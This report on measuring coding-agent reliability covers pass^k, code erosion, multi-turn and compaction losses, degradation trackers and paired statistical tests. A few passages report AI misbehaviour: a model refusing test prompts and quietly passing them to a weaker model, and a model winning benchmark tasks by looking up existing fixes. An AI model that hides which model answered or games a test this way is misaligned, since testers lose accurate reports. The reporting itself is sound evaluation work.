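*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for work like customer service, where every customer needs the right answer. If automatic tests can pick out one good program from five, pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, matters more, and an erratic model with a higher pass@5 is the better choice. A developer can also rerun a failed task, but only if she notices that it failed.

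Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* reports that on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a 61% success rate on a single attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when the chance of success, p, varies between tasks, the average of p^k is at least as high as the average p raised to the power k. Pass^k therefore can't be calculated from a published pass rate and has to be measured by repeating the runs.

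With n runs of a task and c successes, τ-bench estimates pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, that is 21 sets out of 252, or 8%. Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power gives 17%. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power more than an unlucky set lowers it.

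A new version can also become less consistent while its average pass rate stays the same. Suppose 20 tasks that used to succeed in ten out of ten runs now succeed in seven, and another 20 that never succeeded now succeed in three. The pass rate is unchanged, but the developer can no longer rely on the model for the first 20 tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a test that would detect this, comparing which tasks succeed in every run under each of two settings.

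### How small errors add up

If a task takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 1,000 steps, it would almost never succeed.

Agents can recover from most mistakes, though. An agent might misspell a function's name, read the error message and correct it. If it makes a mistake on one step in a hundred and corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

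The same calculation shows why people with long tasks may notice a change that doesn't show up in benchmark scores. Suppose the agent gets slightly worse at recovering and repairs eight mistakes in ten. Its success rate on 10-step tasks falls from 99% to 98%, which would hardly be noticeable on a benchmark. On 100-step tasks it falls from 90% to 82%, so the developer sees nearly twice as many failures.

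The calculation treats mistakes as independent, so it often overestimates the agent's reliability. A wrong assumption that nobody catches can spoil every later step that depends on it, and in software it can remain in the code after the session ends.

### Agents that build on their own code

An ordinary benchmark task ends before the agent has to build on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that each grow over three to eight stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a command-line tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that assumed every file would be Python then has to rewrite much of its code.

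At each stage the agent receives the new requirements and its code from the previous stage, but none of the earlier conversation. A decline between stages therefore can't be caused by an overlong conversation. The hidden tests check only what the program does, so the agent can organise the code in any way.

To measure decay, Orlanski and colleagues use two numbers between 0 and 1. Erosion shows how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function gets a weight:

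weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly one more than its number of branches. Erosion is the share of the total weight that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program has an erosion of 0.50 if it has one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines (weight 160) and ten small functions whose weights also total 160. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, which grows to complexity 24 and 144 lines (weight 288), erosion rises to 0.64.

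Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

The study covered 15 models, each in its vendor's own harness where one existed. The table shows five of them, and its last two columns are averages over all stages.

| Model | Stages passing every test | Stages passing all tests of new features | Stages passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
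|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

No model completed a whole problem with every test passing. The first column is a strict measure because tests from earlier stages still apply, so one early bug can make every later stage fail. The core tests, which cover what the requirements state explicitly, better indicate whether the new feature basically works.

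Between the first stage and the last, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a separate function. Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, partly over code quality, but nobody rejected any code in these runs, so poor code could build up from one stage to the next.

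The later stages may simply be harder, so the falling pass rate doesn't prove that messy code was the cause. For example, searching by code structure is harder than searching for text, however tidy the program is. An experiment could settle this by giving the agent a well-designed program at stage four and comparing its results with those on its own code. Even so, SlopCodeBench comes close to testing how an unchanged agent fares as its own project grows. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains an agent's work across 98 milestones, on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

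The agents' code was also more verbose and more eroded than the code in 473 open-source Python projects, with average verbosity of 0.44 against 0.19 and average erosion of 0.68 against 0.34. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. The patterns of wasteful code came partly from observing agents, which biases the verbosity comparison against them. The rise in verbosity during the runs is more reliable evidence, since nearly all of it came from duplication. The claim that agents' code erodes five times faster is weaker, because it rests on comparing one stage of a small new program with the gap between two sampled commits (saved changes) in a project that may have two million lines.

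Newer models don't always write sloppier code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5. It rose from 0.70 with Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7, though this may be chance, since the test had only 36 problems. Between the same two Opus models, the share of stages passing the core tests rose by eight points. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, which may do better.

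Developers often try to prevent this kind of mess with instructions. Orlanski and colleagues tested one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that asked for a written plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out much cleaner, but in most cases it got worse from stage to stage about as fast as before. A developer who puts such rules in her project file could see a clear improvement in the first week and the same problems again by the fifth, and might think the model had stopped following the rules.

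That result is based on three OpenAI models, and GPT 5.4 was an exception because its code improved between the first and last stages when it was given the list of bad habits. The prompts also raised costs by about 12%. With the list, GPT 5.5 passed every test in 18 stages (9.2%), compared with 29 (14.8%) without it. Part of that drop may be luck, because the figures without the prompts come from each model's best run.

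### Requests that arrive in pieces

Results can get worse over a conversation even when no code accumulates. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025. They split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three hours, and that wrong answer is now part of the conversation it works from.

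The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the request arrived in pieces across several messages. When they got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting itself did little harm. Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between that and a bad run (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they would do it in a given run was much harder to predict. They tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick with what they had written.

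Later models have the same problem in a milder form. Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found losses from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Training can help a lot, at least for small models. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on such conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%.

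Removing a model's earlier replies can keep it from being misled by them, but seems to hurt on programming tasks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that one-sentence summaries of past replies often worked as well as the full text, and that keeping the full text can carry old errors forward. But when Li and colleagues replaced all earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", scores rose by 22 points on tasks that called software functions and fell by 13 points on programming, probably because the earlier replies in a programming task contain a draft that the model needs. A harness that trims old replies to save tokens could therefore show no loss in a general test and still give worse results to people who write code with it.

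### Wrong answers that still sound right

Most of those conversations lasted only a few messages. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested conversations of 100 messages. Each message reported events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asked a question whose answer depended on everything reported so far. The paper tested three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) on 30 conversations each.

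The models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five messages to about 10% after the twentieth. Harder questions didn't cause the drop, since accuracy after message 20 was still only 10% to 14% with the full history in conversations that stayed easy throughout. In those conversations, it was 82% to 86% when the model received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state from a separate program.

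The replies gave little sign of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but its score for not contradicting itself within a reply fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Repeated replies to the same message became more alike. A model working from the wrong number of crates can reason without contradiction and reach the same wrong total every time. Şenol also tried several automatic alarms based on such signals, and none gave a dependable early warning.

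A coding agent is unlikely to collapse like this, partly because it runs on a stronger model. It can also reread the program's files at any time, and these hold the program's current state, much like the correct summary in the experiment. The agent can't look up decisions this way if they exist only in the conversation. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of a long history, many updates and early mistakes, since the summary removed all three at once.

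### Compaction tested from the same starting point

OpenAI found in 2025 that Codex did worse in sessions with more compactions, but those sessions were also longer. In August 2026, Min, Wu and colleagues separated the effect of compaction from that of length in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. Each time the harness compacted the history, they had the agent continue from the same state of the task several times with the recent history intact and several times with only a summary and the last exchange. Any systematic difference between the two sets of runs therefore comes from the compaction.

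The tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing code. The agent can look up almost anything it has forgotten, but the open model MiniMax-M3 still made more errors after compactions. Across 590 compactions, its next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to end in an error. From the second action on, it also repeated more of its earlier calls. With the tightest context limit, it stopped at the point where a run should end in 45% of samples when given a summary and in 67% when given the full history.

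Whole tasks suffered too. These are the results on 168 tasks, with two runs of each:

| | Average pass rate | Solved in both runs | Solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| Compaction, standard prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| Compaction, improved prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% |

The standard prompt is the summary-writing instruction from OpenClaw, an open-source harness. With this prompt, the share of tasks that succeeded in one run and failed in the other rose from 17% to 24%. Min and colleagues wrote the improved prompt by having a model compare summaries that had caused few errors with summaries that had caused many.

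The prompt mattered even more for Kimi-K2.7-Code, whose pass rate fell from 82.7% to 46.1% with the standard prompt but was 84.5% with the improved one. So compaction doesn't have to do much harm, and a vendor could greatly change the quality of long sessions by rewriting a few lines of its summary instructions, without changing scores on short benchmark tasks.

The sizes of these losses don't apply to Claude Code or Codex, because the harness in the main test compacted the history at about 4,000 tokens. That is a tiny fraction of what coding agents now hold, so the harness compacted early and often.

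In September the same team published a follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. From each of 197 compactions, they continued the agent's run nine times with the history and nine times with the summary. The agent needed more steps on average with the summary after 151 of the compactions, but more than five extra steps after only 12. Eleven compactions lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

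The agent's ability to recover explains much of this pattern. After most compactions, it rereads a few things, loses a little time and finishes the task. Once in a while, the summary leaves out something the agent can't easily recover, and the task fails. To a developer, the tool would usually seem fine but occasionally seem to behave erratically. Here too, consistency fell more than the average. With the standard prompt, the average pass rate fell from 84.1% to 78.6%, while the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 78.6% to 68.5%. An improved prompt returned both figures to their earlier levels.

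### Decline within a project

A model that the vendor hasn't changed can therefore seem to get worse when a developer compares her results over the life of a project. In the first week, the program is small, the sessions are short, and she can say everything she wants in one message. By the sixth week, the agent is working around functions that its own edits have made too long, compaction interrupts the longer sessions, and she gives the requirements in pieces as she corrects earlier work.

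It is uncertain how much of this happens in real projects. In SlopCodeBench, nobody reviewed or cleaned up the code between stages. A developer who regularly has the agent clean up might see much less decline. The studies of conversation and compaction used short tasks, tight limits or older models.

The timing of complaints can help show whether models do worse as a project gets older. If they do, someone who started a project in March would become unhappy in April, and someone who started in June would become unhappy in July. Across many users, these complaints would mostly be spread evenly over time. A big model launch could bunch them together, because many people start new projects that week and would run into problems at about the same time.

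Ageing projects can't explain a jump in complaints on a single day, such as 29 August 2025, or problems that start in both new and old projects when an update arrives. They also can't explain why one version does worse than another on the same tasks from the same starting code. Developers can narrow down the cause themselves. If a fresh session with a short written summary of the requirements restores the quality, the long conversation was probably the cause. If the agent still does well on a new, small program but struggles in the old one, the cause may well be the old code. If it now fails at small, self-contained jobs that it used to do reliably, neither explanation fits, and a change in the product becomes more likely.

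## A daily public test of Claude Code and its statistics

MarginLab runs a public tracker that checks whether Claude Code still handles small, self-contained jobs. MarginLab describes itself as independent of the companies that make the models, and it built the tracker after Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro each day, publishes the pass rate by day, week and month, and flags changes too large to put down to chance.

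SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab uses a subset meant to exclude tasks that models may have seen in training. It runs this subset in the ordinary command-line tool, always with the latest release and the top Claude model, according to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The score therefore covers the whole product, including the system prompt, but no one can tell from a drop which part of the product changed.

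### The January alert

In late January 2026, when the top model was Opus 4.5, the tracker's 30-day pass rate was 54% against a baseline of 58%, and the tracker marked the drop as statistically significant. The news was popular on Hacker News, where many users thought it confirmed what they had felt, judging by the copy of the discussion on frontpage.

Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team replied there that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back on 28 January. He told users to update but didn't say that the fault had caused the drop. The fault can't account for the alert. It could have affected at most three of the 30 daily runs, so to lower the monthly average by four points it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by 40 points, from 58% to 18%.

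The strength of the evidence for a drop depends on how precisely MarginLab knew its baseline. If the true figure was exactly 58%, a month of 1,500 runs would differ from it by at least four points by chance about once in 600 times. If the baseline was itself an average of 1,500 runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 37 times. With a baseline of only 350 runs, it would appear about once in six times, so the gap would be very little evidence of a drop.

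A user called gpm suggested that Anthropic might have tuned Claude Code's early prompts too closely to benchmarks and then changed them to suit real work, which would have lowered the score while improving the tool. Nobody tested this, and the cause of the January drop, if the drop was real, remains unknown.

### What 50 tasks a day can detect

The tracker treats each run as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success. With a pass rate p and n runs, the 95% margin of error is

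margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 56%, the 95% margin of error is 13.8 points for one day's 50 runs and 2.5 points for a month's 1,500. The daily threshold of 14 points would catch a very large drop, so a commenter called goldenarm was a little harsh to call it meaningless. But a fault that cut the pass rate by ten points would exceed it on only about three days in ten.

While the tracker covered Opus 4.6, its thresholds were 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for a month's 1,400. The formula gives 5.2 for a week and 2.6 for a month, so slightly smaller changes triggered weekly and monthly alarms than the tracker's stated error rate implies.

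All these margins assume an exactly known baseline. Someone who compares two periods has chance at work in both. The number of runs needed then depends on the statistical power she wants, which is the chance that a test detects a real drop of a given size. For 80% power and the usual 5% error rate, each period needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a drop from 56% to 53% takes about 4,300 runs before the change and another 4,300 after it. At 50 runs a day, that is 86 days on each side, and Anthropic would probably have released another model by then. With one month on each side, the chance of detecting the drop is only 38%.

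Running more tasks would be expensive. MarginLab estimated that its daily runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 per task, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. A co-author of SWE-bench who posts as ofirpress recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at those prices. He also thought overloaded servers might explain some of the variation, but others objected that they wanted the tracker to catch declines under load. Running the tests at several times of day could satisfy both sides if MarginLab also published the scores by hour.

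### The same tasks every day

The formulas treat 1,500 runs as 1,500 separate tasks. If the test repeats the same 50 tasks every day, the monthly margin is too wide for measuring performance on those 50 tasks, and much too narrow for estimating performance on coding tasks in general.

Suppose Claude Code always solves 22 of the 50 tasks, never solves 16, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 12. Its average pass rate is 56%, but only those 12 tasks can vary, so chance moves the daily score by about 7 points either way instead of 14. A tester who accounted for this when comparing one month of daily runs with another would detect a 3-point drop about nine times in ten.

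But she would have learned only about those 50 tasks. Even if she ran them forever, the pass rate on all of SWE-bench Pro could easily be 12 points higher or lower than her result, because her 50 tasks might be easier or harder than the rest.

A single broken task can also look like a broad decline. If a task needs a package from the internet and the package disappears, Claude Code may go from solving that task every day to failing it every day, which lowers the score by two points. Over a month this adds 30 failures, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the evidence for a decline. A list of results by task would show the problem immediately.

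### Spring 2026 and later readings

In early April 2026, during a Hacker News discussion of the log audit that Stella Laurenzo of AMD had filed, one user pointed out that the tracker's status for Opus 4.6 was "Nominal". Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code was then running at the lower default effort and that some sessions were losing Claude's earlier reasoning.

The tracker's results don't contradict what users reported. Anthropic's tests had found medium effort only slightly worse than high. If medium effort lowered the score on MarginLab's tasks by two points, a month of runs would have had about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold. The word limits Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April lasted five days at most, or 250 runs. If the 3% drop Anthropic measured had shown up in those runs as three points, the tracker would have had about a one in six chance of flagging it.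 "Nominal" meant only that MarginLab had found no large drop on these tasks, though many readers would take it to mean more.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a similar daily series on SWE-bench Pro that continued after Opus 4.7 came out. Claude Code's median pass rate over the first 14 days with each model rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7. The pass rate stayed near 65% for a month and then fell to about 52%. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions.

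An 11-point rise between two-week baselines is probably real if Brown used about 50 tasks a day. The later fall is harder to judge because Brown says it covers the last seven days but calls the 52% "today's pass rate". A 13-point drop would be borderline evidence of a change if it came from one day of 50 tasks, but overwhelming evidence if it came from 350 runs. Neither would show the cause, and Brown's suggestions of quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely), routing and load are guesses. Brown sells access to many models through one service, and argues that customers should be ready to switch when one of them declines.

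More recently, on 2 December 2026, AI Stupid Level (2026), a public tracker that runs its own coding, reasoning and tool-use tests, reported no sustained decline in Fable 5.1 over about 70 days.

### Counting only the flips

A tester who can run the old and new versions on the same tasks needs far fewer runs. Suppose each version attempts the same 1,000 tasks once, with these results:

| | New version solves | New version fails |
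|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 495 | 65 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 405 |

The old version solves 560 tasks and the new one solves 530. Both get the same result on 900 tasks, so those tasks can't help decide which version is better. The other 100 are flips, tasks that only one version solves. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 65 or more going against the new version would be about 0.002.

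If the tester treats 56% and 53% as scores on two separate sets of tasks, the p-value is about 0.09, and she would normally conclude that she had not detected a change. Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from which tasks are in the test. Pairing the results removes that uncertainty from the comparison, because both versions faced the same tasks.

This is a paired test, a statistical test that compares two versions task by task. The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it to look only for declines. They work at Amazon and wanted to know whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. If f is the share of tasks that flip and N the number of tasks, and the versions are equally good, the typical chance difference between their scores is

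standard error = √(f/N)

In the example, that is one percentage point, compared with 2.2 if the samples were independent. The formula also shows that the number of tasks a test needs depends on how often results flip. Detecting a three-point drop with 80% power takes about 870 tasks if 10% of results flip and about 2,200 if 25% do, because the same loss is harder to see among more changes in both directions.

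Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran one small model ten times, with a little randomness, on 12,032 questions, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving out roughly that many questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that appeared when they later compressed the model. A tracker with a tight budget could do the same. But developers would be most alarmed if Claude Code suddenly failed a task it had always solved, so a few easy tasks are worth the money.

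### Flips when nothing has changed

Flips alone don't show that a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 25,000 questions at temperature zero, where it should give the same answers every time. Repeating the run flipped 1.3% of the results, and changing the serving software, the type of chip or the number of chips flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%.

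The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only a few digits can get a slightly different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference changes a word, and everything after it may change too. The flips went both ways in nearly equal numbers, and the paired test flagged none of these variants.

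Two compressed versions of the same model show why the direction of flips matters. One had 8.7% flips and no loss of accuracy, while the other had 9.0% flips and lost 0.79 points. Two equally accurate models would show a drop that large by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. An alarm set to go off when more than 5% of results flipped would have gone off for both versions.

The claim in the study's abstract that the method detects drops of 0.3% is less well supported. It rests on a variant of a larger model that lost 0.29 points over about 20,000 questions. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in 40, and Kübler and colleagues tested 17 variants and combined the results for each in three ways.

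Coding agents' results flip between pass and fail much more often than those of models that answer a single question, because agents make random choices at every step and an early choice affects all the later ones. In the experiment with Qwen Code releases, two identical runs had different results on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, a paired test would need about 1,100 tasks to detect a 3-point drop, which is more than the number of public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

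A tester who instead runs each task several times should compare the two versions' success rates on each task, not count every run as a separate flip. For scores that aren't simply pass or fail, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. A computer swaps the labels "old" and "new" at random for each task, thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled data show a drop at least as large as the real one. The task with the missing package then counts as one task that got worse, not as 30.

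The bigger difficulty for a public tracker is getting the old version. MarginLab can install an earlier release of Claude Code, but it can't restore the servers to how they were last month. If it saved last month's results for each task, it can still pair them with new results.

### Many looks, many alarms

A threshold with a 5% error rate is meant for a single test. If the days are independent, someone who checks an unchanged product every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of seeing at least one statistically significant change, up or down, and a 53% chance of seeing at least one significant drop. Over a year, she should expect about nine false drops. Checking the weekly and monthly figures as well gives her more chances of seeing a false alarm. False alarms will be rarer than this if most of the tasks come out the same way every day, because the daily score then varies less than the tracker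 assumes.

One user in the January discussion asked whether MarginLab should correct for these multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 30 daily comparisons, this raises the threshold from 14 points to 22, which makes the daily figure almost useless.

AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley detector, which is designed for checking results repeatedly and adds up small shortfalls over time. Suppose a tool normally scores 56%, and the detector subtracts two points from each day's shortfall before adding it to the total. A day at 50% then adds four, and a day at 56% takes two off, though the total never goes below zero. If the alarm goes off at 30, a single day at 42% won't trigger it, because that day adds only 12, which six normal days cancel. Eight days in a row at 50% would trigger it, although none of them would have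 crossed the daily threshold. A lower alarm level would catch faults sooner but raise more false alarms.

The same problem arises when thousands of users each run their own tests and only the most striking result gets shared. A viral post has been selected from a very large, uncounted number of tests.

### BridgeMind's two different tests

On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for hallucinations (made-up statements), announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from second place, with a score of 83.3%, to tenth, with 68.3%. BridgeMind called the drop proof that the model was "nerfed". The post became one of the main pieces of evidence cited against Anthropic.

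According to VentureBeat, the software and AI researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that small drop seemed to come from one fabrication result that nobody had repeated. If all 30 tasks count equally, the 24 new ones averaged about 64%, so Opus 4.6 did worse mainly because the test had become harder. Calcraft's 87.6% for the first run doesn't match BridgeMind's 83.3%, probably because they weighted the results differently, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

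The date also weakens the claim, because none of the three changes that Anthropic later confirmed was in force on 12 April. Users may still have been right in March, but this benchmark doesn't support them, as a reader could have found by checking whether both runs used the same tasks.

Another post, from 7 April, claimed that somebody had "actually measured" how much dumber Claude had become and put the drop at 67%. That is very close to the log audit's estimate of how much Claude's thinking blocks had shortened by late February. If the post took its number from there, it reported shorter thinking as a loss of intelligence.

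### A daily test of everyday tasks

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily test for people who don't program. It has about 105 short tasks in 11 groups, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word, finding the shortest route on a transit map or counting the clothes in a closet. The models answer through their APIs without tools, and an answer counts only if it matches the expected text exactly. A full run on 16 models costs less than $50.

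The published results cover 17 to 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and they swapped ranks between test days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take such swaps as a sign that performance varies meaningfully from day to day, but they report no significance test, and chance is enough to explain them. The two models were one point apart, and a score of 73% on 105 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, or somewhat less when models are compared on the same tasks.

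Two DeepSeek models had the largest swings because they were tested on fewer tasks. They can't process images, so they ran only the four text groups, about 35 tasks in total. With that few tasks, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score slipped between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The change may have caused the dip, but the dip was slight, and with so many models tested on so many days, some small dip was likely to come just before any announcement. Running the same tasks 20 times on each side of the date would have given much better evidence. To save money, GardenBench also tests some of the most capable models less often than daily, so it could miss a short fault in one of them.

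Anthropic's models often added reasoning when told to give only the answer, and GardenBench, which requires an exact match, marked those replies as wrong. If a model began to do this more often, its score would fall even if its answers were just as good. The same ambiguity arose in the GPT-4 dispute of 2023.

GardenBench is most useful to developers alongside a tracker like MarginLab's, because GardenBench bypasses the harness. If Claude's scores fell on both in the same week, the likely cause would be the model or its servers. If only the Claude Code score fell, the harness would be the more likely cause. The April faults didn't affect programs that called the models directly, so GardenBench could not have detected them.

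### Testing whether the served model is the same

A tester can also check whether the model behind an API is still the same one, without measuring its quality. In one method, Model Equality Testing, the tester sends the same prompts many times to the served model and to a copy she trusts, such as published weights on her own machine. A statistical test then estimates how likely the two sets of replies would be to differ this much if they came from the same model.

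Suppose a tester collects 200 replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy of a model and 200 from the served model, and the trusted copy answers "yes" 60% of the time while the served model does so 45% of the time. If the two models were the same, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000. The 400 one-word replies cost almost nothing, while 400 coding tasks would cost about $1,000 at MarginLab's prices. If an API returns the probability of each word, the tester can compare those probabilities directly and needs even fewer replies.

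The method can show that a served model differs from the reference, but not that it is worse. The served model might be better, or the difference might come from harmless rounding like that in the experiments with Llama. The tester also has no trusted copy of Claude or GPT models, so she has to save replies in advance and compare later ones with them. If she sends her prompts through Claude Code, a new system prompt will change the replies even when the weights are the same.

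A test like this can also go wrong if prompts are routed to different models by topic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8. Outside testers could not readily tell which model had answered. On ProgramBench, the test of recreating existing programs, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score there would not have measured Fable 5. A tester who used only harmless everyday prompts would have seen no change in Fable 5 and missed the substitution.

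### Faults that daily scores miss

A tracker can't detect faults that its tasks never trigger. The caching bug that Anthropic confirmed in April, for example, occurred only after an hour's pause, which MarginLab's tasks don't include. They also can't reveal problems that build up over several compactions or weeks of work on one codebase. Nor can they show that a model has stopped asking questions, since nobody is there to answer them.

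Other faults affect too few sessions for the tracker to detect easily. If one session in 20 lands on a bad server and its chance of success drops by 30 points, the average falls by 1.5 points. Detecting that with two independent samples takes about 17,000 runs in each, or nearly a year of MarginLab's testing before the change and nearly a year after it. The tracker also can't detect a fault limited to a cloud platform it doesn't use or an hour when it doesn't run. In principle, a vendor could recognise a well-known tester's account and give it better service than other accounts. Commenters raised this in January, though nobody has shown that Anthropic did it.

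The test could also miss a decline if Claude can look up the fixes. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit of 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts by Cursor, which sells a competing tool. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from public sources in 63% of its successes. Its score fell by 14 points when it had no access to the project history or the internet. If MarginLab's runs allow such lookups, Claude could become much worse at reasoning about code and still find the answer online. A change to web access could also lower the score even if Claude's reasoning stayed the same.

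Hyrax (2026) also reports that nearly a third of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and that OpenAI estimated this limits scores to about 70%. If MarginLab's selection contains the same proportion of broken tasks, around 15 of the 50 daily tasks fail whatever Claude does, so running them adds expense every day but no information about Claude's performance.

MarginLab also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls, which can reveal changes that don't affect the pass rate. If Claude Code still solved 56% of the tasks but needed 60 tool calls for each instead of 40, the status could remain "Nominal" even though developers waited longer and used up their allowances sooner. These measures also vary less than pass-or-fail results, so 50 tasks a day may be enough to detect a change in them within a week.

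## Blind comparisons on a developer's own work

MarginLab's tasks come from other people's projects, and automatic tests grade the results. A developer can also compare two versions of a tool on her own work and grade the results herself, as long as she doesn't know which version produced each result. Researchers first did this on a large scale with code completion, where the editor suggests the next few lines as the developer types.

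### Copilot Arena

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that showed completions from two unnamed models, one above the other. The developer could press tab to accept the top one, press shift+tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both by typing on. Accepting a completion counted as a vote for its model. The extension put the two in random order, so a habit of taking the top one favoured neither model. It also waited until both were ready before showing them, so a fast model couldn't win by appearing first.

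Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which suggests that many users read both, though some probably didn't. When *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused the votes, it kept only those for the bottom completion, because a user may press tab to accept the top one without reading the other.

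A DeepSeek coding model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest in the blind comparisons. Chi noted in a Carnegie Mellon University article that developers in online communities named the same favourites. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order, but its correlation with most of the benchmarks was at most 0.1. Small models such as GPT-4o mini tended to do better on the benchmarks than with developers, perhaps because only 18% of the developers' work resembled the algorithm puzzles that many benchmarks use.

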